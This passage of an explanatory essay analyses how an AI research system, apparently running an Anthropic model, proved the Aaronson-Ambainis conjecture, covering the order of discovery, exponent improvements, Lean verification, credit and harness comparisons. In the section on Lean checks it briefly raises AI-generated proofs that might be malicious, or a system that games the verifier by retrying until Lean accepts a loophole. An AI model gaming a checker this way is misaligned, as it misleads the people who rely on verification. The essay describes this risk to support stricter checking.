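Proofs that the system wrote down together share a number in the last column, so the column has two 1s, three 3s and no 2, 4 or 5. The system first proved the determinant and antipodal inequalities. On the third day of the run, it wrote down proofs of the two-sided inequality, the all-pairs inequality and the bijection theorem, along with the first complete proof of the conjecture. It later added the integration over all levels, and finally the averaging over coordinates, which removes the weak variables.

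The timeline gives only one time, the third day, but the order of the proposals and proofs implies a little more. The determinant inequality was the fifth proposal but was in the first pair of proofs, so the system had proposed the first five items before it proved any of them. The bijection theorem was the sixth proposal and was proved on the third day, so the system made the first six proposals within the first three days. Only the averaging step may have been proposed later.

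### Working backwards from a target

In the paper, five of the seven items form a chain in which each implies the next: the bijection theorem, the determinant inequality, the antipodal inequality, the all-pairs inequality and the two-sided inequality. The system proposed these five in reverse order, except that it proposed the antipodal inequality before the all-pairs inequality. Only five of the 120 possible orders are at least this close to an exact reversal.

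This suggests that the system worked backwards, as mathematicians often do, starting with a statement that would imply the conjecture, then looking for something that would imply that statement, and so on until it reached something it could prove. The two-sided inequality is a natural target because low-degree polynomials were already known to have small certificates. It was also the hard part to find. Huffstutler and colleagues already had ideas similar to the rest of their short proof, but nothing that could do what the inequality does.

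The timeline does not show how the instances got from their goal to the two-sided inequality. Putting fractional certificates into Kahn, Saks and Smyth's inequality does not by itself produce a statement about influential variables, because that inequality does not mention influence. It also becomes trivial when applied to the yes-inputs and no-inputs of a single function, because no input can satisfy the certificates of both a yes-input and a no-input, so both of the probabilities it compares are zero.

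The system seems to have worked forwards in only one part of the chain, probably because of the literature. An instance that had read Reimer's work, or Kahn, Saks and Smyth's, would have good reason to start with opposite inputs, as they did, to get the antipodal inequality, and then to sum it over subcubes to get the all-pairs inequality.

The system first proved results at the other end of the chain, where most of the difficulty lay. The bijection theorem and the determinant inequality take up about eight pages of the paper, the antipodal inequality about one, and the all-pairs and two-sided inequalities about five more. With the determinant and antipodal inequalities proved, the system could finish the chain by adding up over subcubes and removing the lengths.

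### Why the bijection theorem came so late

The system proved the determinant inequality before the bijection theorem, although the paper presents the inequality as a corollary of that theorem. The system's original proof of the inequality must therefore have been different from the one in the paper.

The short proof by Huffstutler and colleagues shows one way to do this. They pick a term of lowest degree in the same determinant and define the weight of a term as the sum of the lengths of its bits. The number of bits whose flips change the answer gives an upper bound on the chosen term's weight, and the wings give a lower bound. Together, the bounds prove the inequality they need without identifying which rearrangement of the inputs produced the term.

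The system may have done something similar and noticed afterwards that the term has to come from a rearrangement with useful properties. It would then have extracted the bijection theorem, a stronger statement, from a finished argument. Turturean does not confirm this, but it would explain why the theorem that opens the written proof was only the sixth proposal.

Blanc and colleagues explain the proof from the top down, starting with the two-sided inequality and ending with the determinants. They chose this order to make the argument easier to follow, and it happens to be much closer to the order of discovery than Turturean's presentation is.

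### An idea that had to wait

The integration over all levels has the longest gap between proposal and proof. The system proposed it second, after the two-sided inequality, but completed it only after the first full proof of the conjecture.

It could not have worked straight away, because the two-sided inequality gives an influential bit for each level at which we cut the polynomial, and the bit may differ from level to level. Integrating the inequality over all levels therefore bounds an average of the largest influence at each level, rather than the influence of any single bit.

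The all-pairs inequality avoids this problem because it contains a sum over all the bits, with the same lengths at every level. We can integrate the sum term by term to get each bit's average absolute change, and then look for the largest one. The all-pairs inequality was the fourth proposal, and the system did not prove it until the third day. The instances may have tried the integration earlier and failed, or put it aside, but Turturean does not say which.

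### How reliable is the order?

The second column is less reliable than the first. Turturean describes it as the order in which a proof can "best be identified, retrospectively, as first written down". Somebody had to go back through the run's output and decide which text counted as the first proof of each statement. That often takes judgement, because a draft may contain the main idea but leave a gap, or prove a slightly different statement. PSI has not published the output, so nobody outside the company can check these decisions.

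The evidence that the system worked backwards comes mostly from the first column, and this warning does not apply to that column. But the table covers only statements that ended up in the paper. If the system also proposed twenty other inequalities that were false or useless, its path was much less direct than it looks in the table.

### What happened on the third day

PSI's announcement and the timeline both place the first complete proof "during the third day" of the run. That is 48 to 72 hours into the run if the days are counted from its start. If they are calendar days, it could be little more than 24 hours, because the run could have started late one evening and produced the proof soon after midnight on the third day. Neither source gives the duration of the Lean check that followed.

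Swayne kept PSI's wording, but other reports shortened it to "three days". For example, 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article, puts the three days in its headline and mentions further down that the system improved the result twice more.

The three days cover only the first proof, whose bound was much weaker than the published one. The two improvements came from later work on related open problems, in which the system used the proof's intermediate results. PSI has not said how long the improvements took.

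### From exponent 22 to exponent 7

The first complete proof gave c = 22 in the conjecture's bound, (v/d)^c. Integrating over all levels lowered c to 11, and averaging over coordinates lowered it to 7.

The table shows the bounds these exponents come from, for polynomials with values from −1 to 1. The last column gives the guaranteed influence for variance 1/4 and degree 20, the highest degree that ten quantum queries can produce.

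| Version | Bound | Exponent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete proof | Var⁸/(2²³π¹²d¹²) | 22 | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Integration over all levels | Var³/(144π⁸d⁸) | 11 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Averaging over coordinates | √15/(500π⁴) × Var^(5/2)/d⁶ | 7 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The timeline gives only the exponent, 11, for the middle version. The table shows the bound that the paper's argument yields without the averaging step. This bound leads to the same exponent, so it is probably the one the system had at that stage.

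The exponents make the improvement look larger than it was, because they also make up for the constants in the bounds. For values from 0 to 1, the first bound is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ × v⁸/d¹². The case that requires the largest exponent is v = 1/4 and d = 1, where the bound is 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. This is between (1/4)²² and (1/4)²¹, so the exponent has to be 22. Without the constant, 12 would have been enough. The power of the degree d, which matters most when d is large, fell from 12 to 8 and then to 6.

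Turturean credits the exponent 7 to the averaging step together with the bound of 4d² on the total average change L. If the system had used the certificate bound π²d² for L instead, the powers of the variance and the degree would have been the same, but the constant would have been about 2.5 times smaller, which would have raised the exponent to 8.

The first version already proved the conjecture, which requires only some fixed exponent, but its bound was very weak in practice. With variance 1/4, it improves on Defant, Mastyło and Pérez's older exponential bound only from degree 15 upwards, while the published version does so from degree 4. For the ten-query simulation discussed earlier, an exponent of 22 would give about 7 × 10¹⁰³ classical queries instead of 6.6 × 10³⁴. Doubling the quantum queries would multiply the number of classical queries by about 8.4 million instead of 256.

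The factor π¹²d¹² in the first bound is the sixth power of π²d², the paper's bound on the cost of a certificate. So the system almost certainly had this certificate bound, with the same constant, by the third day, although the timeline does not list it. The first bound's exponents also match those of Blanc and colleagues' random-level argument, so the first proof probably ended in a similar way, with a single well-chosen level.

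### When did the run take place?

The paper is dated only "November 2026", so the best evidence for when the run took place is Aaronson's remark, in a post of 8 November, that PSI had told him about the proof "several weeks ago". In the same post, he uses "a few weeks ago" for a large batch of proofs that OpenAI released in early October. If he means roughly the same length of time by both phrases, PSI told him in the first half of October or not long after.

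The next steps also took time. Aaronson referred PSI to Blanc and colleagues, who read the proof and sent comments. By 6 November they were already writing their exposition, and Aaronson could link to a version two days later. The system is therefore very unlikely to have found the first proof in the last days before the announcement.

The earliest possible date for the run is less clear. The paper cites work from as late as September 2026, but only as background, and Turturean could have added those citations when he edited the draft. The run probably took place in October or somewhat earlier.

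Aaronson doesn't say which version of the proof PSI told him about, so each of the two improvements may have come before or after PSI told him. Both came before 6 November, when PSI published the paper with the exponent 7.

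## What did people do, and how was the proof checked?

In the paper's AI disclosure, Turturean attributes the mathematical statements to AI models and takes responsibility for the paper's correctness. Several other people checked the work or commented on it. The table draws on his disclosure and acknowledgements, PSI's announcement, and the exposition by Blanc and colleagues.

| Work | Who did it |
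|---|---|
| Scoping the problem | Turturean |
| Building and running the harness | Turturean, on PSI's infrastructure |
| Searching the literature | Instances of the Anthropic model |
| Finding the theorems and proofs | Instances of the Anthropic model |
| Asking for work on related open problems | PSI |
| Writing the Lean code | Not stated |
| Commenting on the Lean formalization | Phiala Shanahan |
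| Auditing the proof | Jim Halverson |
| Writing the first draft of the paper | An instance of a non-public Anthropic model, at Turturean's request |
| Reviewing and editing the draft | Turturean |
| Reading the proof from outside PSI and explaining it | Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan |
| Taking responsibility for correctness | Turturean |

Turturean does not explain what scoping the problem involved. He may only have chosen the conjecture and written it down, or he may also have suggested an approach. The clearest human intervention came after the first complete proof, when PSI had the system work on related open problems. That work led to the better exponents.

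Halverson's audit was an internal check because, according to Aaronson, he and Turturean led the effort. It is unclear from the acknowledgements whether Shanahan, a physicist, is connected with PSI.

Nobody has said who or what wrote the Lean code. Turturean writes only that the proof "has been formalized", and PSI announced that Lean accepted it. Models probably wrote most of the code. Translating a new proof into Lean by hand usually takes much longer than writing it on paper, and PSI had three successive versions checked before 6 November. Anthropic's models were also capable of the job, as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours shows. Who wrote the code matters less than who wrote the paper, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, but it does affect which extra checks are sensible.

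### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. People and models usually write the proof with tactics, which are commands that make Lean construct the detailed steps. Lean's kernel then checks those steps against the rules of Lean's logic. If the kernel accepts them, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries the file uses.

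The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes several further checks. The simplest is to list the axioms a theorem depends on. Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which it treats as an extra axiom. A complete proof should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The next check uses a tool called lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again to catch code that bypassed the kernel the first time.

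The most demanding check uses a program called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statement. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, including every definition the statement relies on, and can pass the proof to several independently written kernels. The manual recommends this check for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The precaution makes sense even if no deception is involved, because a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its output could find a loophole by accident.

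Turturean's disclosure mentions the kernel check but none of the stricter ones. Since the code is public, any reader can run them.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows how far such checking can go. Levent Alpöge released the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checkers, some written by outside contributors in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which gave the volunteers a head start.

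### Does the formal statement match the conjecture?

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so a person has to. PSI formalized two results from the paper, the main theorem (Theorem 1.1), which covers values from −1 to 1, and Corollary 1.2. The corollary translates the theorem into the original terms of Aaronson and Ambainis, with values from 0 to 1 and the exponent 7. A reader who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true can compare the Lean version of Corollary 1.2 with the original conjecture, which Turturean quotes in full.

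That means checking a few definitions, where a small mistake could make the theorem worthless. For example, the polynomial has to stay between 0 and 1 when every variable is 0 or 1. If the Lean file required this for all real values of the variables, only constant polynomials would qualify, since every other polynomial is unbounded. The variance would then always be zero, and the theorem would be trivial. Or if the file defined influence as the sum of the squared changes over all inputs instead of their average, every influence would be 2ⁿ times larger, and the theorem would follow from the easy bound of 4v/n. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version.

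The explicit exponent in the bound (v/d)⁷ removes another risk. If the theorem had only "some constant c" as its exponent, a careless formalization might let c depend on the number of variables, which would again make the statement easy to prove. Polynomials of degree 0 also need care, because Lean defines division by zero to give zero. Corollary 1.2 handles them by stating that the degree must be at least 1 whenever the variance is positive.

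All of this is far less work than checking a paper of about 60 pages. The statement involves only polynomials and averages over finitely many inputs, so a mathematician who can read Lean could compare it with the conjecture in an afternoon.

The formalization doesn't cover the whole paper. Turturean's list of formalized results omits the consequences for quantum computing, which rest on the 2009 argument of Aaronson and Ambainis and on the older translation of quantum algorithms into polynomials. Experts have known both for years. The list also omits the two-sided inequality, but the final proof doesn't need it. Blanc and colleagues give a written proof of that inequality, so readers don't have to rely on Turturean's.

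Lean also checked the code, not the English text. The paper could still contain a gap or misstatement that the code does not, especially since a model wrote the first draft. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking system called OSVerify, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Somebody had to read the paper to find out whether the written argument was sound and to learn why the theorem is true.

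### The outside readers

Aaronson put PSI in touch with Blanc, Docter, Strassle and Tan, who were an obvious choice after their August result on parallel queries. Turturean and Halverson shared the proof with them and suggested they write an exposition.

Blanc and colleagues called the proof "a huge result" in a message that PSI quoted in its announcement. They said it extends several lines of work and that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way". PSI chose to publish that message, so the group's own exposition of the proof is better evidence of what they thought. In it, they present the conjecture as proved and credit all the key ideas to the original proof.

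Besides checking the paper line by line, they reorganised the argument into four main steps and replaced some parts with simpler ones, which made the proof shorter but weakened the exponents. Replacing parts of an argument is hard without understanding how they fit together, so this rewrite is stronger evidence that the proof is correct than a referee's approval would be.

The four say in an authors' note that they used Anthropic's public models while working on the exposition. They don't say how much the models helped. They might have repeated a mistake from a model's explanation of a step, but the resulting proof is short, and other experts can check it without any model. The four received no money from Anthropic or PSI. Their listed funding comes mainly from American government agencies, foundations and university fellowships, and includes a Google Research Scholar Award.

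Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it on 8 November. He said he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. The Lean check rules out a hidden gap like the one in the withdrawn 2019 proof, but it would not reveal whether PSI had formalized the wrong statement. People who have worked on the conjecture for years would probably recognise if the paper proved something else.

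A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of a more famous conjecture with only one of these checks, a Lean certificate. The Unique Games Conjecture is a central statement about how hard it is to solve optimization problems approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the day after the release that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it and had to ask the model to gather basic claims scattered across the text. PSI avoided this by waiting a few weeks for experts to read its proof before announcing it.

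### A second route, four days later

On 10 November, Thomas Huffstutler, David Miloschewsky and Supartha Podder of Stony Brook University posted their short proof. It first builds the classical simulation without using polynomials, then derives the influential variable from that simulation.

They start with a yes-or-no problem that comes with a promise, meaning that the inputs are guaranteed to meet some condition. They then look for a completion, a function that gives the right answer on the promised inputs and some answer on all the others. If the completion is simple enough, a classical algorithm can compute it with few queries on most inputs. The same researchers developed this framework with Upendra Kapshikar in an earlier paper, where they also restated the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture as a question about completions.

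To build the completion, they give each promised input a list of non-negative weights, one for each bit. For any yes-input and no-input, they take the smaller of the two weights at each bit where the inputs differ, and require these to add up to at least 1. Let M be the smallest possible value of the largest total weight at any input. By an earlier result of Anurag Anshu, Shalev Ben-David and Srijita Kundu, M is at most of order T² if a quantum algorithm solves the problem with T queries.

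Each input's weights define its distance to any other string as the total weight of the bits on which the two differ. The distances from a yes-input and a no-input to the same string always add up to at least 1, so no string can be close to both. The completion outputs yes if a string's distance from the nearest yes-input is below some level between 1/4 and 3/4, and no otherwise.

For example, suppose every promised input has either all its bits equal to 0 or at least half of them equal to 1, and the task is to tell which. A weight of 2/n on each bit works at every promised input, so M is at most 2. If a fraction q of a string's bits are 1, its distance from the nearest yes-input is 1 − 2q when q is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. With the level at 1/2, the completion answers yes when more than a quarter of the bits are 1. This agrees with the original problem on all the promised inputs, and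 it is very stable because a random string almost never has close to a quarter of its bits equal to 1.

For a well-chosen level, the influences of the completion add up to at most a constant times M, and every promised input has a fractional certificate of size at most 4M. Huffstutler and colleagues then use the special case of Turturean's inequality that they prove themselves to get an influential bit. The classical algorithm queries this bit, and they repeat the argument on the remaining inputs.

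As in the simulation by Aaronson and Ambainis, each query uses up part of the total influence. Suppose that if the algorithm stopped and guessed the more common output, it would be wrong on a fraction m of the strings that match the query answers so far. By the inequality, some bit then has influence at least of order m²/M². The algorithm may be wrong on a fraction ε of the promised inputs, which make up a fraction δ of all strings, so it can stop once the average of m is at most εδ. Until then, each query uses up at least (εδ)²/M² of a total of order M. The number of queries needed is therefore at most of order M³/(εδ)², which is T⁶/(εδ)².

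The first version of this argument did not cover polynomials. Montanaro, who had proved an early special case of the conjecture, asked whether the argument also implied the conjecture about influential variables. The three then added an appendix showing that it does, though with a much weaker bound than Turturean's.

People and AI shared the work differently here than at PSI. The three researchers brought the framework and the plan, and used ChatGPT 5.6 and ChatGPT 6 to explore them until Turturean's inequality supplied what they were missing. Their disclosure does not mention whether they also used AI to write the short proof. The proof gives another self-contained derivation of the newest and hardest-to-find part of Turturean's argument.

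### Who should get the credit?

Accounts differ on who found the proof. PSI credits its research system, running an Anthropic model. Blanc and colleagues write that Turturean discovered the proof using that system with the model. Aaronson congratulated Turturean, Halverson, PSI "and of course Claude". The headline of Swayne's article calls the proof "AI-assisted", which seems to understate the AI's role, since models produced all the mathematical statements.

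The paper has one human author and discloses the models' role before the table of contents. This largely follows the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of mathematicians and other scholars published in June 2026. The declaration asks researchers to disclose the tools they use but to keep credit and responsibility with people.

One reason to do so is that an author has to answer for the paper. If somebody finds a mistake, Turturean can correct or withdraw the paper, while the instances that found the proof finished their work long ago. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which a model can help cause a result without being able to vouch for it.

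*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs in another area of mathematics, warns that researchers may hide substantial help from AI if they would lose credit by admitting it. Losing credit would hurt early-career researchers most, since they depend on recognition to get jobs. Turturean could have written a vaguer disclosure, and others will be less likely to follow his example if his openness counts against him.

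The main objection is that an author's name on a paper is no longer good evidence that the author worked through its ideas. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe how one of them had to give a journal an opinion on a paper that he came to suspect was entirely AI-generated. The paper disclosed that AI had helped to prepare it, but not how much. He had no particular doubts about its correctness, but he could no longer presume that the author had worked through the ideas.

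Turturean's disclosure is much more specific than that one, but it also leaves unclear how well he understood the proof. He reviewed and edited a draft of about 60 pages, and he could have mastered every step or relied on Lean and Halverson for the difficult ones. Hadari and Koberda admit that human authorship was never a guarantee of understanding. Someone can produce a correct paper by mechanical calculation with little thought about what it means, or study an AI-generated proof until they understand it deeply.

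In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He also considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof meets the second standard, because Blanc and colleagues have explained it in detail. The disclosure does not establish whether the proof's author could give such a talk.

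Another objection is that a list of authors is too crude for work like this. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* proposes at least five categories of contribution, so that people can get credit for infrastructure, for example, without being responsible for the text. Under such a scheme, Turturean's harness would count as a separate contribution. Halverson, who helped lead the effort but appears only in the proof paper's acknowledgements, might get more credit, and so might the people at Anthropic who built the model, whom the proof paper doesn't name. A published list of who did what would address much of this objection without making a model an author.

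Under the declaration, authors should also credit the earlier work that made a result possible, since AI models often fail to do so. Turturean does this well. He says in his abstract that others' work inspired steps of the proof, and in his introduction he names Tal, Gilmer, Saks, Srinivasan, Agarwal, Ben-David, Reimer, Lovett and Zhang. He is less thorough about computing resources, which papers should also disclose under the declaration.

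Tao would go further and give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for explaining, refereeing and absorbing solutions. By that standard, the exposition is one of the most valuable contributions to this result. Its four authors do not intend to publish it in a journal or at a conference, so universities and funders that count publications may give them little credit for it.

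## How much of the result came from the harness and how much from the model?

Aaronson writes that he doesn't know how much PSI's harness contributed compared with the model. If the model was mainly responsible for the proof, other researchers could probably get similar results with a comparable model and fairly simple software. If the harness was essential, PSI has a method that others lack.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* quotes a popular definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model, including Lean and any search tools. Their contributions don't simply add up, because any proof needs the model and one this difficult may also need the harness. Instead of dividing the credit, it is easier to ask how much the chance of success would change if we replaced one and kept the other.

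### What would settle the question

One useful experiment would be to run the same model in a very simple harness that lets it write a proof, check it in Lean and try again. This run would need the same token budget as PSI's, since a harness that runs many instances of the model may do better just by using more computation. If the model still found the proof about as often, PSI's design added little. A second experiment would be to keep PSI's harness and replace the model.

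Both experiments would need repeated runs, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made repeated attempts at conjectures from a set of 68. It proved one in all four attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. (The budget and the agent's configuration varied, which may explain some of the difference.) A system that succeeds a third of the time has about a 30 percent chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures with the simple harness would be weak evidence that the model needed PSI's harness.

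The experiments have also become harder to do properly since PSI published the proof, because they now require a model that was trained before 6 November and has no internet access.

PSI has not reported any comparison that separates the harness's contribution from the model's. Neither PSI's announcement nor Turturean's paper mentions a run with a simpler harness, a run with another model, or a second attempt from scratch.

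### What the harness may have contributed

The timeline contains one hint that the harness mattered. The system had the idea of integrating over all levels early but didn't use it until after the first full proof. If the run produced more text than fits in one context, either the harness must have stored the idea or another instance must have thought of it again. The final theorem also combines results from separate areas of mathematics, so instances working on different parts had to share what they found.

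Supervision is harder to credit to either the harness or the model, because the model supplied the supervisors' judgement and the harness let them act on it.

Aaronson's other remark could also be evidence for the harness. OpenAI's release of 6 October, which included the Unique Games proof, contained what Aaronson describes as 372 huge results. He was surprised that his conjecture was missing. "Surely they tried it," he wrote, and asked whether it was really so much harder than the problems OpenAI had solved. If OpenAI did try, PSI succeeded where a much larger company with very capable models had failed.

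But Aaronson was guessing that OpenAI had tried. Even a confirmed failure wouldn't tell us much about the harness, because PSI also used a different company's model. The same problem affects any comparison with Huffstutler and colleagues' four months of work with ChatGPT, since their model, software and way of working all differed from PSI's.

### What Anthropic's models did elsewhere

Within three weeks of PSI's announcement, Anthropic released proofs of more famous conjectures. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which came a few days after its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, and researchers have regarded it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent are similar-looking formulas for a square table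 of numbers. The determinant can be computed with relatively few additions and multiplications, and the conjecture is that the permanent cannot.

These proofs make it more likely that PSI's model could have succeeded in another harness. They do not show that it could have succeeded without one, since Anthropic may have used an elaborate harness. Anthropic's model may also have been newer than the one PSI used. OpenAI released its own proof that VP ≠ VNP, with a slightly weaker bound, later on the same day as Anthropic. By late November, two companies with different models could produce results at this level.

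The attempts in *FrontierMath Erdős* suggest that some open problems don't require a huge system either. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts at the three conjectures mentioned above each cost $154 to $617 and took 8 to 41 hours. But the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture may well be harder than these, and the model resolved only five of the 68 problems across all attempts.

### Experiments that keep the model fixed

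The most relevant controlled experiments are in *RMA* by Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who built a harness for research mathematics called Research Math Agents. The harness keeps a permanent store of proof drafts, known gaps, failed attempts and notes on the literature. In each round, one part looks for gaps in the current proof and ranks them by how serious they are and how much else depends on them. Another part then tries to repair the highest-ranked gaps, and is given only the records relevant to each repair.

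On 40 unpublished problems, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 12.5 to 42.5 percent. The benchmark's organisers ran and graded both systems themselves, three times each, but did not give them equal computation.

A fairer test used ten problems from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research questions whose solutions have not been published. Zhao and colleagues compared their harness with a generic loop in which the model criticises and revises its own proof. Both had a total budget of $1,850. Mathematicians who did not know which system had written each proof passed eight of the harness's ten solutions and four of the loop's. With only ten problems, the difference could be luck. Even if the harness solved every problem the loop did, the two systems would differ on only four problems, and if they were equally good, one or the other would win all four an eighth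 of the time.

The group's most careful experiment changed only the harness's memory. The full version kept separate records that it could look up individually, while the other version kept summaries. Both used the same model, instructions, tools and budget of $100 per problem. On 30 problems, mathematicians passed 25 proofs from the full version and 16 from the version with summaries. On 17 of the problems, only one version's proof passed, and in 13 of those cases it was the full version's. If the memory made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen just under 5 percent of the time.

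Bigger changes to the memory had bigger effects, although a language model graded these results. Removing all memory between rounds lowered the average score from 8.5 to 2.6. Giving each instance the entire store, instead of a relevant selection, lowered it to 3.4.

These results support the idea that a long search for a proof needs good memory. They are weaker evidence about PSI's harness, because PSI has not disclosed how its memory works. Zhao and colleagues also designed the system they were testing, used an older model than PSI probably did, and ran the memory experiments on problems that people had already solved. A stronger model might need less help from the harness or make better use of it.

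*AutoformBench* (2026) found that the choice of harness can matter very little. In the benchmark, models translate advanced mathematics into Lean. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 of 341 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming, and 211 in a loop that the researchers used for all models. But feedback from Lean was essential. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, two other models solved between 36 and 45 when they could run Lean on their attempts. Without it, one solved four and the other solved one.

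Translating mathematics into Lean depends on Lean more than finding a new proof does. But Anthropic reports that writing Lean also seems to help Claude with new results, because it can check its hypotheses on partial proofs. Turturean does not say whether the instances could use Lean during the search. If they could, an important part of the harness was a free public tool.

### Some harnesses make little difference

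Comparisons between complete systems are less informative, but they show how much harnesses vary. In the second batch of First Proof, the organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro against three academic harnesses, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) defines as code that calls publicly available models. Zhao and colleagues had their own panel of mathematicians grade the same systems. ChatGPT passed three problems at a total cost of $117. The UCLA harness also passed three, at about 41 times the cost, while the Princeton harness passed one and the third, ProofCouncil, passed seven.

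In the third batch, released in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three other systems solved four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed, so the results don't establish that better models are closing the gap with the best harness.

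A harness can also hinder the model. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a harness in which three models judged each proposed proof. In one round, two found real mistakes and the third returned only a technical error, but the harness recorded all three responses as rejections. That proof was wrong, but the same fault could make a system discard a correct one.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic's two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem come closest to the comparison that PSI has not published. They used related models and very different harnesses.

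In the first effort, several attempts failed because the instances lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The instances succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so that an instance can see what to work on next. According to Anthropic's record of the run, they started on Prove2Me on 7 August and finished the proof on 17 August. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, says that Prove2Me made the proof possible. DAPLab has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's account of the failed attempts supports the claim.

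The second run did not use Prove2Me. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 instances general-purpose tools, including a file-sharing system, an ordinary database and Lean. One instance led and the other 999 helped. They organised their own work and finished in 28.7 hours.

| | PSI's run | First Fermat run | Second Fermat run |
|---|---|---|---|
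| Task | Find a new proof | Formalize a known proof | Formalize it again |
| Model | Unnamed, from Anthropic | Internal, similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Instances | Not disclosed | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | First proof on the third day | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | Not disclosed | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Human steering during the run | Work on related problems after the first proof; otherwise not disclosed | Occasional high-level instructions | None |

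At Anthropic's list price for Fable 5.2, the second run's output would have cost about $80,000.

The second run suggests that a better model can replace much of a specialised harness. But the second run also used many more instances, and Martin and colleagues supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The list covered some of the planning that Prove2Me had helped with before. The instances also still needed a place to share their work, which the database provided.

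No proof was known when PSI's system started, so nobody could have given it such a complete list of milestones. It had to come up with statements like the two-sided inequality itself. The Fermat runs are therefore better evidence about how instances coordinate than about how they find new ideas. They suggest that PSI needed a harness with some shared memory to coordinate its instances, but not necessarily an unusual one. The new ideas must have come mainly from the model, unless Turturean's instructions contained more of them than he has disclosed.

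Human direction can make a large difference in such projects. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes another project that translated a known proof into Lean. Mathematicians clarified what the agents had to prove, and engineers organised the work. The project cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers, not counting people's time. PSI has not disclosed whether its system received similar direction before its first complete proof.
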